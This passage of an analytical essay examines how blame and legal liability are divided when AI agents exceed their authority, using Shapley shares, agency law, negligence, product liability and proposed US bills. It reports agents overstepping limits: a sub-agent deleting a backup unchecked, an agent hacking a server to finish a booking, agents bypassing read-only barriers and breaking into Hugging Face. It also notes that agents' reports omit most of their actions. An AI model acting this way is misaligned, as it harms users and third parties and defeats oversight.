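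A forum often does not know exactly how each party behaved. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add a property called Blackstone consistency, which requires that no party get more blame under uncertainty than it would if the forum knew all the facts. The property is named after the jurist who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. A forum can satisfy it by working out each party's blame in every scenario that fits the evidence and assigning the lowest amount.

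Suppose nobody kept the orchestrator's message, so the forum cannot tell whether it contained the rule. The Shapley shares are then:

| | Firm (A) | Orchestrator (B) | Sub-agent (C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the rule was missing | $15,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| If the rule was there | $45,000 | $0 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| Lowest amount for each | $15,000 | $0 | $45,000 | $60,000 |

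Nobody pays too much, but $30,000 of the loss is unassigned. The orchestrator's supplier pays nothing because the message is missing, even though the supplier may be the party that failed to keep it.

In the researchers' simulations, relying on a single best estimate of the agents' policies typically over-blamed an agent, and did so more as uncertainty grew. The Blackstone-consistent version of the Shapley value never over-blamed anyone, but it assigned less total blame as uncertainty increased. The Blackstone-consistent versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when uncertainty was fairly small.

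Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that under-blaming is also harmful, because lower penalties encourage bad conduct. Leniency is easier to defend when the gap in the evidence is nobody's fault. If a party had a duty to keep a record and did not, the forum could instead assume that the missing record would have counted against that party. In this example, that assumption would restore the full $90,000.

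### Norms and the choice of relevant causes

All these calculations start from a list of three faults, but the loss had many other necessary conditions. The backup would have survived if the firm had not asked for any deletions that night, or if the storage service had rejected the command. The request and the execution of the command therefore both pass the but-for test, yet nobody would blame the firm or the service for them. The label, the dropped rule and the missing check count as faults because each departs from what somebody was supposed to do.

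In *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) give a formal account of security failures. Each party has a prescribed program, and the investigator looks for departures from it that actually caused the violation. They use the film *Flight* to show that a departure may not be a cause. A pilot breaks the rules by drinking and taking cocaine before his plane goes into a dive, but the dive happens because maintenance staff had not replaced a worn component. They suggest that the pilot might lose his licence, while the staff could face a much heavier penalty for the deaths.

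Their method searches the log for a minimal sequence of actions that could reproduce the violation, then discards actions that only kept the process moving. In their main example, a user asks three "notaries" whether a server's key is genuine and trusts the majority. All three falsely confirm the key, but any two would have been enough to mislead the user. The method therefore finds three independent causes, one for each pair of notaries. By the same reasoning, the backup case has two sufficient sets of faults: the missing check with the wrong label, and the missing check with the dropped rule.

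The choice of norm can change the shares more than the choice of formula does. Suppose the firm had told the sub-agent never to open the resources it deleted, to protect customers' privacy. The sub-agent would then have been following instructions when it didn't check them. The only remaining faults would be the wrong label and the dropped rule. Either would have been enough to cause the loss, so the Shapley shares would be $45,000 each for the firm and the orchestrator. The sub-agent's share would fall from $60,000 to zero, even though it did the same thing. A forum should therefore establish what each party was supposed to do before it calculates shares.

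### Causal share and blameworthiness

A party with a large causal share doesn't necessarily deserve much blame. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the rest have 0. But if each marksman thought it equally likely that any of them had the live bullets, each has a "degree of blame" of 1/10, the degree of responsibility he should have expected before firing.

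Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness also considers what else the party could have done and what it would have cost. For an action a and an alternative a′, it is

δ × (N − extra cost of a′)/N,

where δ is how much more likely the bad outcome was under a than under a′. The extra cost counts as zero if a′ was cheaper. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N means that cost excuses less. The party's overall blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

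Suppose a competent operator who saw only the name "test-old" would think there was a 5% chance that it held something the firm needed. Checking would have removed that risk at an extra cost of 1, with N set at 20. The sub-agent's blameworthiness is then 0.05 × 19/20, or about 0.05. If the sub-agent had also seen backup software writing to the resource every night, the chance might have been 80% and its blameworthiness 0.76. Its Shapley share is $60,000 either way, so a forum needs to inquire separately into what a party could foresee. The probabilities here are invented, and a real forum would have to argue about them.

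The probabilities used to judge a party need not be the ones it had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, and judge him by what he would have learned from them. With AI agents, investigators can likewise ask what a competent operator would have inferred from the available information, without having to establish what a language model "believed". Intention is harder to handle this way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat it as a separate ingredient of moral responsibility, and Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes measuring it after the fact in agents whose decisions follow a probabilistic model.

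Judging each party separately can leave every party with almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of the fishermen overfish. Each correctly expects the others to overfish, so each can say that his own restraint would not have saved the fish, and his blameworthiness is close to zero. The firm could make the same excuse if it knew that the orchestrator usually dropped rules.

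Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to judge the group first, then divide its blame among the members using the Shapley value. The group's blame depends on how much less likely it could have made the outcome by coordinating, and is reduced according to how difficult coordinating would have been. If the fishermen share no language, coordinating is very difficult and the group deserves little blame. The firm and the orchestrator's supplier have a much weaker excuse, because they could have agreed on a checklist in an afternoon.

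### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that, for some machines, an inquiry into blame will find nobody who qualifies. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour and to intervene.
2. The behaviour of a machine that learns depends on its experience as well as on rules that its makers wrote.
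3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot predict or prevent some of the things it does.
4. The machine is not a suitable bearer of responsibility either.
5. So for some harms, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Most current agents do not retrain themselves as they work, but the second step still largely applies to them because a language model's behavior comes from training rather than from rules that someone could read in advance.

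The usual reply is that someone chose to deploy the machine, and people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they don't control the particular act that follows. This challenges the first step, which assumes that responsibility requires such control. Someone who lets an unpredictable animal loose in a crowd can foresee that it may bite someone, though not whom. Similarly, the firm could not have predicted that the sub-agent would delete this backup on this night, but it could have limited the sub-agent's credentials to the five test environments.

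Growing evidence about agents has strengthened this reply. A deployer who knows about results like those from AuthorizationBench cannot plausibly call an unauthorised deletion unforeseeable. The deployer is more blameworthy on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure because the risk was foreseeable and there was an easy alternative.

The reply closes only part of the gap. It works less well when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm, and it holds the deployer responsible for taking a risk, which may deserve less blame than the damage suggests. Matthias's argument therefore applies best to novel failures by carefully restricted agents, and the backup case is not such a failure.

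### Many hands and the nearest operator

In large organisations the difficulty is often the opposite, because too many people contributed. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He would judge each official by what that person contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it, rather than blame whoever is at the top or everyone collectively.

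When an AI agent is involved, the missing check may involve both a developer whose model does not inspect things before deleting them and a deployer who left a confirmation step switched off. If either precaution would have saved the backup, a forum could count two faults instead of one. The Shapley shares then become $37,500 each for the developer and the deployer, and $7,500 each for the firm and the orchestrator. The firm's share halves only because the forum has described the same events in more detail. Before using such shares, a forum needs a principled way to decide who counts as one contributor, such as treating each company as a unit. The law then determines which company has to pay.

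Blame can also fall mostly on one person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although the design of the system had left them with confusing information and little time. These case studies show that blame can be misplaced in this way, but not how often this happens.

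The engineer listed in the firm's register as the sub-agent's owner is an obvious candidate for this treatment, because her name is easy to find, while discovering that the orchestrator dropped the rule takes weeks. But she had no power to stop the job, so nothing she could have done would have made the loss less likely. Her δ is therefore zero, and so is her blameworthiness.

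## Which person or company answers in law

To recover its $90,000, the firm in the backup case would have to show that a particular company owes it the money on a recognised legal ground. Causal shares may help a court to divide damages, but they do not establish that a company is liable. The firm could sue the companies that supplied the orchestrator and the sub-agent, but not the agents themselves, because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment.

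In 2022 a traveller called Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* attributes the phrase "a separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is the tribunal's summary of the airline's position.

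*Moffatt* is weak authority for larger cases because other courts do not have to follow a small claims tribunal, the award was about C$800, and the chatbot only gave information. But the standard American text, the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), supports the same conclusion. It is the American Law Institute's summary of the law on people who act for others, and its official commentary treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

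Calling an agent a tool does not settle whose tool it is. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over Comet protects the developer under computer-access statutes but might leave the user to answer the platform's complaint, although the court did not hold any user liable.

### What carries over from agency law

Over centuries, courts have developed rules for deciding who is legally responsible when a human agent goes beyond instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) both compare those rules with the problems that AI agents raise. Desai and Riedl point out that a legal agency relationship requires both sides' consent, and software cannot consent. Neither paper proposes that courts simply apply the rules to software, but the rules are still useful as analogies, some more than others.

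Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m. and picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The employer never mentioned price, but the choice was probably within the assistant's authority because it was reasonable given the urgency.

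The test applies fairly well to AI agents if a court asks what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood. In the backup case, a human assistant who found six candidates for five deletions would have had good reason to ask which five the firm meant, so deleting the backup would fall outside actual authority.

A case sometimes depends on what an agent actually knew or believed, which is harder to determine. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after a glitch. The validity of the trades depended partly on whether one side knew of the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the trading program. That approach is workable for a program that follows fixed rules, but a language model's developer may not have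 thought about the disputed transaction at all.

Apparent authority protects third parties when an agent exceeds its instructions. The principal must still honour the deal if the principal's words or conduct led the third party reasonably to believe that the agent had authority. Suppose a company tells its suppliers to accept orders from its purchasing agent but privately limits each order to $10,000. If the agent orders $25,000 worth of parts, a supplier who didn't know about the limit can hold the company to the order. This rule needs little adjustment for software because it depends on the principal's conduct and the third party's belief, not on the agent's state of mind.

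A company may be able to claim compensation from a human purchasing agent who ignored its limit, but if the agent is software, the company has to look for a claim against the supplier. Desai and Riedl explain that a human agent who does not reveal whom they represent becomes a party to the contract, so the seller always has somebody to sue. That rule does not help a seller who deals with an anonymous AI agent, because the seller has nobody to sue until the agent's operator is identified.

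Ratification is a principal's approval of an unauthorised act after the event, and it has the same effect as permission in advance. A company that keeps and uses the $25,000 worth of parts may thereby ratify the order. The rule is easy to apply to AI agents because it concerns only the principal's choice, but the principal must know the important facts. Agents' reports mention only a small fraction of their actions, so a user who approves a summary has not ratified what it left out.

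The last of these rules is scope of employment. An employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, but not for wrongs they commit while pursuing their own purposes. An AI agent that oversteps is usually trying to finish its task, so if courts treated agents like employees, deployers would pay for nearly every excess. But the rule applies to human employees, and extending it to software would be a large step for a court to take on its own.

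A different part of agency law could have the opposite effect, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal had. A client is therefore less exposed than an employer. Kolt warns that applying this principle naively would reward companies for failing to control their AI agents, since the claim against an operator would weaken as the agent became more autonomous.

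### How far human rules help

Kolt thinks the traditional methods of controlling agents mostly fail with software. Employers use pay, penalties and reputation, which do not motivate an AI agent by default. Designers could make an agent value its own resources, but that would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure, including liability for companies that are negligent in designing, deploying or supervising agents.

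Desai and Riedl agree that penalties do not work on software, but they see less need for new law. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look for engineering and commercial practices that already prevent those harms. Their main example is the application programming interface, or API, a fixed format in which one program can request something from another. A shop's API can require proof of identity and payment and reject any request that does not comply. They argue that such controls, together with credit card rules and platforms' buyer protection, can restrain software more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit restrains a person.

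This works when the other system checks the right thing. In the backup case, the storage service received a correctly formatted command from an account with permission to delete, and it could not detect that the firm wanted the backup kept. Comet used customers' accounts on Amazon against Amazon's wishes, although Desai and Riedl also maintain that an agent cannot complete a purchase without the seller's cooperation. An agent can get around an API that the seller controls by operating the website as a person would.

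Their approach is also mainly about prevention, while a court has to decide who pays after prevention has failed. Kolt suggests two criteria for that decision: which party was best able to prevent the harm, and which has the resources to repair it. The first gives each company a reason to use the control it has. The second makes compensation more likely, but it is harder to defend because a wealthy developer might end up paying for a small deployer's carelessness.

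### Negligence when nobody expected the act

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of loss. AI agents complicate each requirement. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA 2026) convened a working group of lawyers to study who bears the loss when agents deviate from instructions despite safeguards. The resulting discussion paper, published in May, covers only civil liability and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Rahmat Lim's *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents*.

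In one of the paper's examples, recounted in The Business Times, a woman tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up at midnight for a class. The server that holds the data it needs about her is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks the server, gets the data and exposes other people's personal information. Its reasoning record shows that it recognised how serious this was and would normally have asked her first, but it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

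The people whose information leaked have no contract with anyone involved, so they would probably have to rely on negligence or data protection law. The user is a poor target because she asked for a class booking, and nothing suggests she was careless unless she had switched off a safeguard. The company that deployed the assistant is a better target because it chose the agent's tools and could have required approval before unusual actions. The developer of the model may be the only party able to change the underlying behaviour, but it may never have heard of the company whose server the agent attacked, so a court might hesitate to find that it owed that company's customers a duty.

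The defendants' most promising argument is that the harm was unforeseeable. The law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the specific hack that The Business Times says nobody could have predicted. After results like Lim and Neo's with read-only files, a deployer can hardly deny knowing that agents sometimes bypass barriers to finish a task. It is less clear that bypassing a minor barrier in a file system makes a cyberattack foreseeable, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

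Kolt questions whether the requirement that harm be foreseeable should apply to AI agents, since their behaviour is unpredictable and outsiders can see little of it. Dropping the requirement would stop companies from avoiding liability for agents they deploy without understanding, but it would also make a careful company liable for an accident that nobody could have guarded against. A middle course is to treat deploying a poorly understood agent with broad permissions as the negligent act. The claimant would then have to show only that some serious overstepping was a foreseeable result of the deployment.

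Whether a company has breached its duty of care depends on what a careful company would have done. Under the Restatement, a human agent must show the skill normal in similar circumstances, and more if the agent has special expertise. Kolt notes that a similar rule would hold a specialised medical or financial agent to a higher standard than a general-purpose one. Such a rule sounds fair but could encourage well-resourced developers to offer only general-purpose agents and leave specialised ones to companies with less money for safety.

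Causation may be the most expensive part to prove. The class-booking hack could have resulted from the wording of the request, a gap in the deployer's rules or the model's training. To determine which, a claimant would need logs, training data and proprietary code that ordinary claimants rarely see, and even full access may not settle the question.

### California's rule on autonomy

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants in civil actions from arguing that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system. In the class-booking case, neither the deployer nor the developer could use the defence that the agent decided by itself to hack the server.

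The statute does not make anyone liable. The claimant still has to prove every element of the claim, and the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer could therefore concede that the model's autonomy is no defence, then use much the same facts to argue that it could not have foreseen what the model did. The statute's main effect is that a defendant can reduce its liability by showing that another person or company was at fault, but not by blaming the software.

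### Defective products

In product liability, a claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, follows this rule and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must take account of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale.

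The directive also lets a court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume a defect, so a supplier would weaken its own defence by withholding its orchestrator's messages. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. These presumptions are rebuttable, so the supplier could still try to prove that the product was sound.

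The directive's main limitation is the kind of loss it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, or purely financial loss. If an agent deleted the only copies of Emily's family photographs while tidying her email, she might have a claim. The firm that lost its backup would not, nor would the user whose agent bought an unwanted ticket to Japan.

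American law is less settled because product liability developed around physical goods. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, treating the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design. Claims over an agent that caused only financial loss would face a further obstacle, because American product liability generally excludes purely economic loss.

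Making companies pay regardless of fault still gives them a reason to test their agents, because a company pays only when its agent causes harm, and testing that prevents harm saves it money. The Business Times disagrees, arguing that the incentive to test disappears if a company that tested thoroughly owes the same payout as one that did not. Its objection is stronger for harms that testing cannot reduce, where liability without fault works like compulsory insurance and makes the product more expensive.

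### When a payment counts as authorised

Legal rules about authority to make payments can differ greatly from what the principal permitted. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a user's agent was supposed to buy baking supplies but bought a plane ticket instead. The purchase was outside the mandate, but whether it was "authorised" under American payment law depends on how the agent paid, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

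| Form of payment | Main rules | When the agent exceeded its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's bank account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | Presumed authorised if the consumer supplied the credentials, unless the bank had notice that permission was withdrawn |
| Consumer credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | Authorised if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority |
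| Business payment order or wire transfer | Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | Usually binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

If the agent paid from the user's bank account with credentials the user had given it, the user would probably have no claim against the bank. The result would be different if the user had told the bank beforehand that the agent no longer had permission. A private instruction to the agent would not change the result, because the bank can check the credentials but cannot know about the instruction.

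Regulation E refers to a "person" to whom the consumer gave the means of access, but an AI agent is not a person. A court could still reach the same result by treating the company that runs the agent as that person, or by treating the agent as the consumer's own tool.

Users have slightly more recourse if they paid by credit card. The purchase probably still counts as authorised, because entrusting card details to an agent arguably gives it apparent authority. But consumers can separately dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Mondaq warns merchants that customers may dispute a purchase simply because they dislike what an agent chose. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, although it had no part in the agent's mistake. In the case of the ticket, the airline could reply that it provided exactly what the agent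 ordered.

These rules don't settle disputes between the user and the platform that supplied the agent. The outcome depends on general contract and agency principles, and on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive. The ticket to Japan is an easy case because nobody asked for a flight. Mondaq describes a harder one, in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable itinerary was an implied condition. The platform could answer that the user could have set a minimum connection time but didn't.

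A reasonable reading of the request favours the user here, just as an assistant authorised to choose a courier would not be authorised to choose one that arrived too late. The result would be different if the connection were tight but feasible. Platforms can reduce these disputes by asking users to confirm unusual purchases, but Mondaq acknowledges that making users review the terms of every purchase would make the product less attractive.

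The card networks are trying to make the mandate easier to prove. Visa requires companies that provide agentic payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records of each transaction. Complying may protect a platform from the network's penalties, but it does not prevent a customer from suing for breach of contract. The records could help the customer if they show that the agent ignored a limit the customer had set.

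### Contracts along the chain

Most agents reach their users through several companies, and contracts largely determine which of those companies pays for a loss. Desai and Riedl expect the terms for AI agents to resemble existing software terms, which typically disclaim any promise that the product will work perfectly. Suppliers of business software also commonly cap their liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year, and may require the customer to supervise the product's output. Such terms can leave a customer with nearly all of a loss that the supplier's product caused.

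These terms bind only the parties who agreed to them. In the class-booking example, the user may have accepted that the agent could behave unexpectedly, but the people whose information leaked did not. Consumer law may also override some terms. The EU directive prevents manufacturers from using a contract to exclude liability to an injured person. In January 2026 a Singapore minister said it was "too early" to settle liability for the agent itself, but that consumer protection laws still applied (*Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*, The Business Times).

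Contracts can also make responsibility follow the chain of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues propose that if A delegates to B and B to C, and C's work causes a loss, A should claim from B, who then claims from C under their own agreement. This spares A from having to investigate companies it has never dealt with. Similarly, under the Restatement, a human agent who appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct, and normally needs the principal's consent to make the appointment.

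In long chains, however, each claim takes time and costs money, and one insolvent company can leave the next company in the chain with the loss. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down, which in effect insures the user, or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

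In the backup case, a firebreak would have made the orchestrator either stop and ask the firm or accept liability on its supplier's behalf before passing the work to the sub-agent. If it had asked, the firm might have noticed the strange sixth item, provided that the request listed everything due for deletion. If it had gone ahead, its supplier would have owed the firm the whole loss. An agent cannot take on a debt, so a company with enough money or insurance has to promise to pay. Suppliers will also charge for the risk, and an agent that stops too often is much less useful. Firebreaks are therefore best suited to irreversible actions, where one interruption is minor compared with the possible loss.

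### The backup case in court

The Shapley shares for the backup were $15,000 for the firm's wrong label, $15,000 for the orchestrator's dropped rule and $60,000 for the sub-agent's missing check. The amounts the companies would actually pay depend on who supplied the sub-agent and on what terms.

Suppose first that the firm bought the whole service from the orchestrator's supplier, which used another company's sub-agent. The firm has no contract with that other company, so its obvious claim is against the supplier. Negligence would be an awkward basis for that claim. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss between parties to a contract, and they disagree about whether lost data counts as property damage. The dropped rule also fails the but-for test, because the loss would have happened even if the rule had not been dropped, although courts often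 make an exception when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the loss.

A contract claim is simpler. If the supplier promised to delete only what the firm specified, deleting the backup broke that promise, whichever agent was at fault. The supplier would be liable for the sub-agent's missing check as well as its own orchestrator's omission. An American court may also decline to let the firm's bad labelling reduce the damages, and the supplier would then owe the full $90,000.

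The table shows some other results if the court or the contract does reduce damages for the firm's own fault. The Shapley shares determine the size of the reduction. The liability cap of $12,000 is invented.

| Legal position | The firm bears | The orchestrator's supplier pays the firm | The sub-agent's supplier reimburses the orchestrator's supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's supplier answers for its subcontractor | $15,000 | $75,000 | Up to $60,000 |
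| The same, but the sub-agent's supplier is insolvent | $15,000 | $75,000 | Nothing |
| The same as the first, but with a $12,000 cap | $78,000 | $12,000 | Up to $12,000 |
| The firm deployed the sub-agent itself | $75,000 | $15,000 | Does not apply |

Only the first row can match the causal shares, and only if the sub-agent's supplier pays in full. With the cap, the firm's loss rises from $15,000 to $78,000, although nobody's conduct has changed. In the last row, the firm bears most of the loss because a system it chose to run failed to make the check. It might recover some of that loss from whoever sold it the sub-agent, but another cap would probably apply.

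AB 316 would stop either supplier from arguing that the sub-agent had acted autonomously, but both could still cite the label. The EU directive would not help the firm, because the firm is a company and the data it lost was professional. The engineer named in the firm's register as the sub-agent's owner is an unlikely defendant, since she had no control over the job and promised no one that the backup was safe.

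If the backup held a customer's records that the firm had promised to preserve, the customer could claim its whole loss from the firm. The firm could not argue that its label was only a sixth of the cause, because it had promised to keep the records, not just to label them correctly. The $12,000 cap would not limit the claim either, because the customer never agreed to it. The firm would have to pay the customer first and then try to recover what it could from its suppliers.

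## Sanctions and whom they can reach

A sanction can compensate the victim, deter future wrongs, incapacitate the wrongdoer or reform it. If the orchestrator's supplier has to pay for the lost backup, the payment compensates the firm and may deter the supplier from being careless again. Revoking the sub-agent's credentials incapacitates it, because it can no longer delete anything. Requiring every delegation to include the rule about backups is a reform.

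These purposes require different things of the target. Only someone with money can compensate a victim, and deterrence works only on someone who can foresee a sanction and wants to avoid it. Incapacitation requires none of these, so it works on software as well as on people. Reforming an agent means changing its instructions, permissions or training, whether or not anyone is penalized.

### How large damages should be

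A supplier that escapes liability for most of the losses it causes has too little reason to prevent them. The legal economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed a correction in *Punitive Damages* (1998):

damages = harm / probability of being held liable.

Suppose courts hold suppliers liable for only one in four losses like the firm's, because customers don't notice the others or can't prove who caused them. If damages equal the $90,000 harm, each loss costs the supplier $22,500 on average. The supplier would then save money by skipping a precaution that costs $30,000 per loss prevented, even though each prevented loss would save its customers $90,000. Under the rule, damages rise to four times the harm, or $360,000, so each loss costs the supplier $90,000 on average and the precaution becomes worth buying.

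The extra $270,000 is meant to deter and does not compensate anyone. The customer who wins gets four times its loss while the other three get nothing, so a legislature might prefer to collect the extra amount as a fine.

The rule requires an estimate of how often wrongdoers escape liability, and nobody has a reliable figure for AI agents. If courts assumed a one-in-four chance of being held liable when the true chance was one in two, suppliers would pay $180,000 on average for a $90,000 loss. Some might respond by making their agents ask for confirmation at every step, or by leaving the market. Better logs would help by raising the chance of liability, which allows lower damages.

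Wrong attributions also weaken deterrence. Suppose a court blames a careful supplier for one in ten such losses that somebody else caused. At $360,000 in damages each time, a careful supplier expects to pay $36,000 per loss and a careless one $90,000. Being careful then saves $54,000 per loss instead of $90,000. Raising damages further would restore the difference, but careful suppliers would also pay more for other people's mistakes.

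The rule fails completely when the defendant cannot pay. The table assumes one chance in four of liability.

| Damages | What the supplier can pay | Payment if held liable | Average payment per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | $1,000,000 | $90,000 | $22,500 |
| $360,000 | $1,000,000 | $360,000 | $90,000 |
| $360,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $12,500 |

Economists call the supplier in the last row "judgment-proof". Doubling the damages again would not change what it pays, and a small company that runs agents with broad permissions could easily be in this position. Compulsory insurance would provide money for victims, but it preserves the incentive to be careful only if the insurer charges careless suppliers more. Otherwise, deterring a judgment-proof company requires a non-monetary sanction, such as a ban or prosecution.

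### Fines, bans and market access

Damages also provide no sanction when an agent exceeds its authority without causing a loss. Emily, whose agent deleted promotional emails she did not need, has nothing to claim. But a public authority can fine a company without showing that anyone lost money, and can restrict what the company does next.

Several American proposals would apply both powers to AI companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of certain systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Systems that their operators offer to others must also have earned at least $500 million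 in the previous year.

The bill might not cover even the incident that preceded it. It covers systems that companies offer to third parties and incidents that occur outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, using a model that OpenAI had not released. A sanction limited to released products therefore leaves out the period before release, when a developer knows least about what its agents will do.

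Without waiting for Congress, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked the court to bar the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such an order would incapacitate OpenAI in one line of business and cost it far more than most fines. It would also affect customers uninvolved in any incident, so a court would need strong evidence that a narrower order would not work.

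Losing access to other companies' platforms can also be a serious penalty for a company that sells agents, because an agent that cannot log in anywhere is of little use. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Under an earlier draft described by Biometric Update, agent providers could lose their registration for breaching their duties. Platforms could also refuse a provider that failed to register, repeatedly facilitated fraud or carried on after a user withdrew consent. Because these penalties would fall on the provider, renaming the agent would not avoid them. But many platforms run their own agents and might have commercial reasons to find fault with a competitor.

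Some sanctions on a company destroy part of its software. A New York law on companion chatbots for minors, in force from January 2027, allows civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). The law does not concern agents that exceed their authority, but it shows that a court can order software destroyed in a case where the defendant is the operator, which then loses what it spent on training.

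### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Criminal law usually requires proof of a mental state, which is hard to establish when nobody at the company knew what the agent was doing. Dickinson Wright explains that the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentional access without authorisation. A company whose agent breaks into a server to finish a task may not have intended any unauthorised access.

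On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would narrow this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill has three main parts:

- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not implement reasonable safeguards.
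- The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences.

Hawley defends the bill as a deterrent. He told a Senate hearing that AI companies would take more care in training agents if they knew they would be liable for what the agents did. Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to face prison, which would deter even the head of a company that could not pay a fine.

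It is less clear whose recklessness counts. In MeriTalk's summary, the agent "recklessly causes" the damage, so a court might have to decide whether software can be reckless. But in an opinion piece quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley described users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way". That version is much easier to apply, because a court can examine what the user knew, which permissions they gave and which warnings they ignored.

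If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could avoid liability by never testing whether its agents could hack. Because the standard includes "had reason to know," a developer that does not test can still be liable if other evidence should have alerted it. People could still dispute what counts as a reasonable safeguard, and well-resourced developers would probably find the standard easier to meet.

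The bill fits the agent that hacked a server to book a class much better than the sub-agent that deleted the backup. The sub-agent used valid credentials with permission to delete, on systems the firm had opened to it, so a prosecutor would struggle to argue that the deletion was hacking. The bill would therefore leave many cases of agents exceeding their authority to contract and negligence law.

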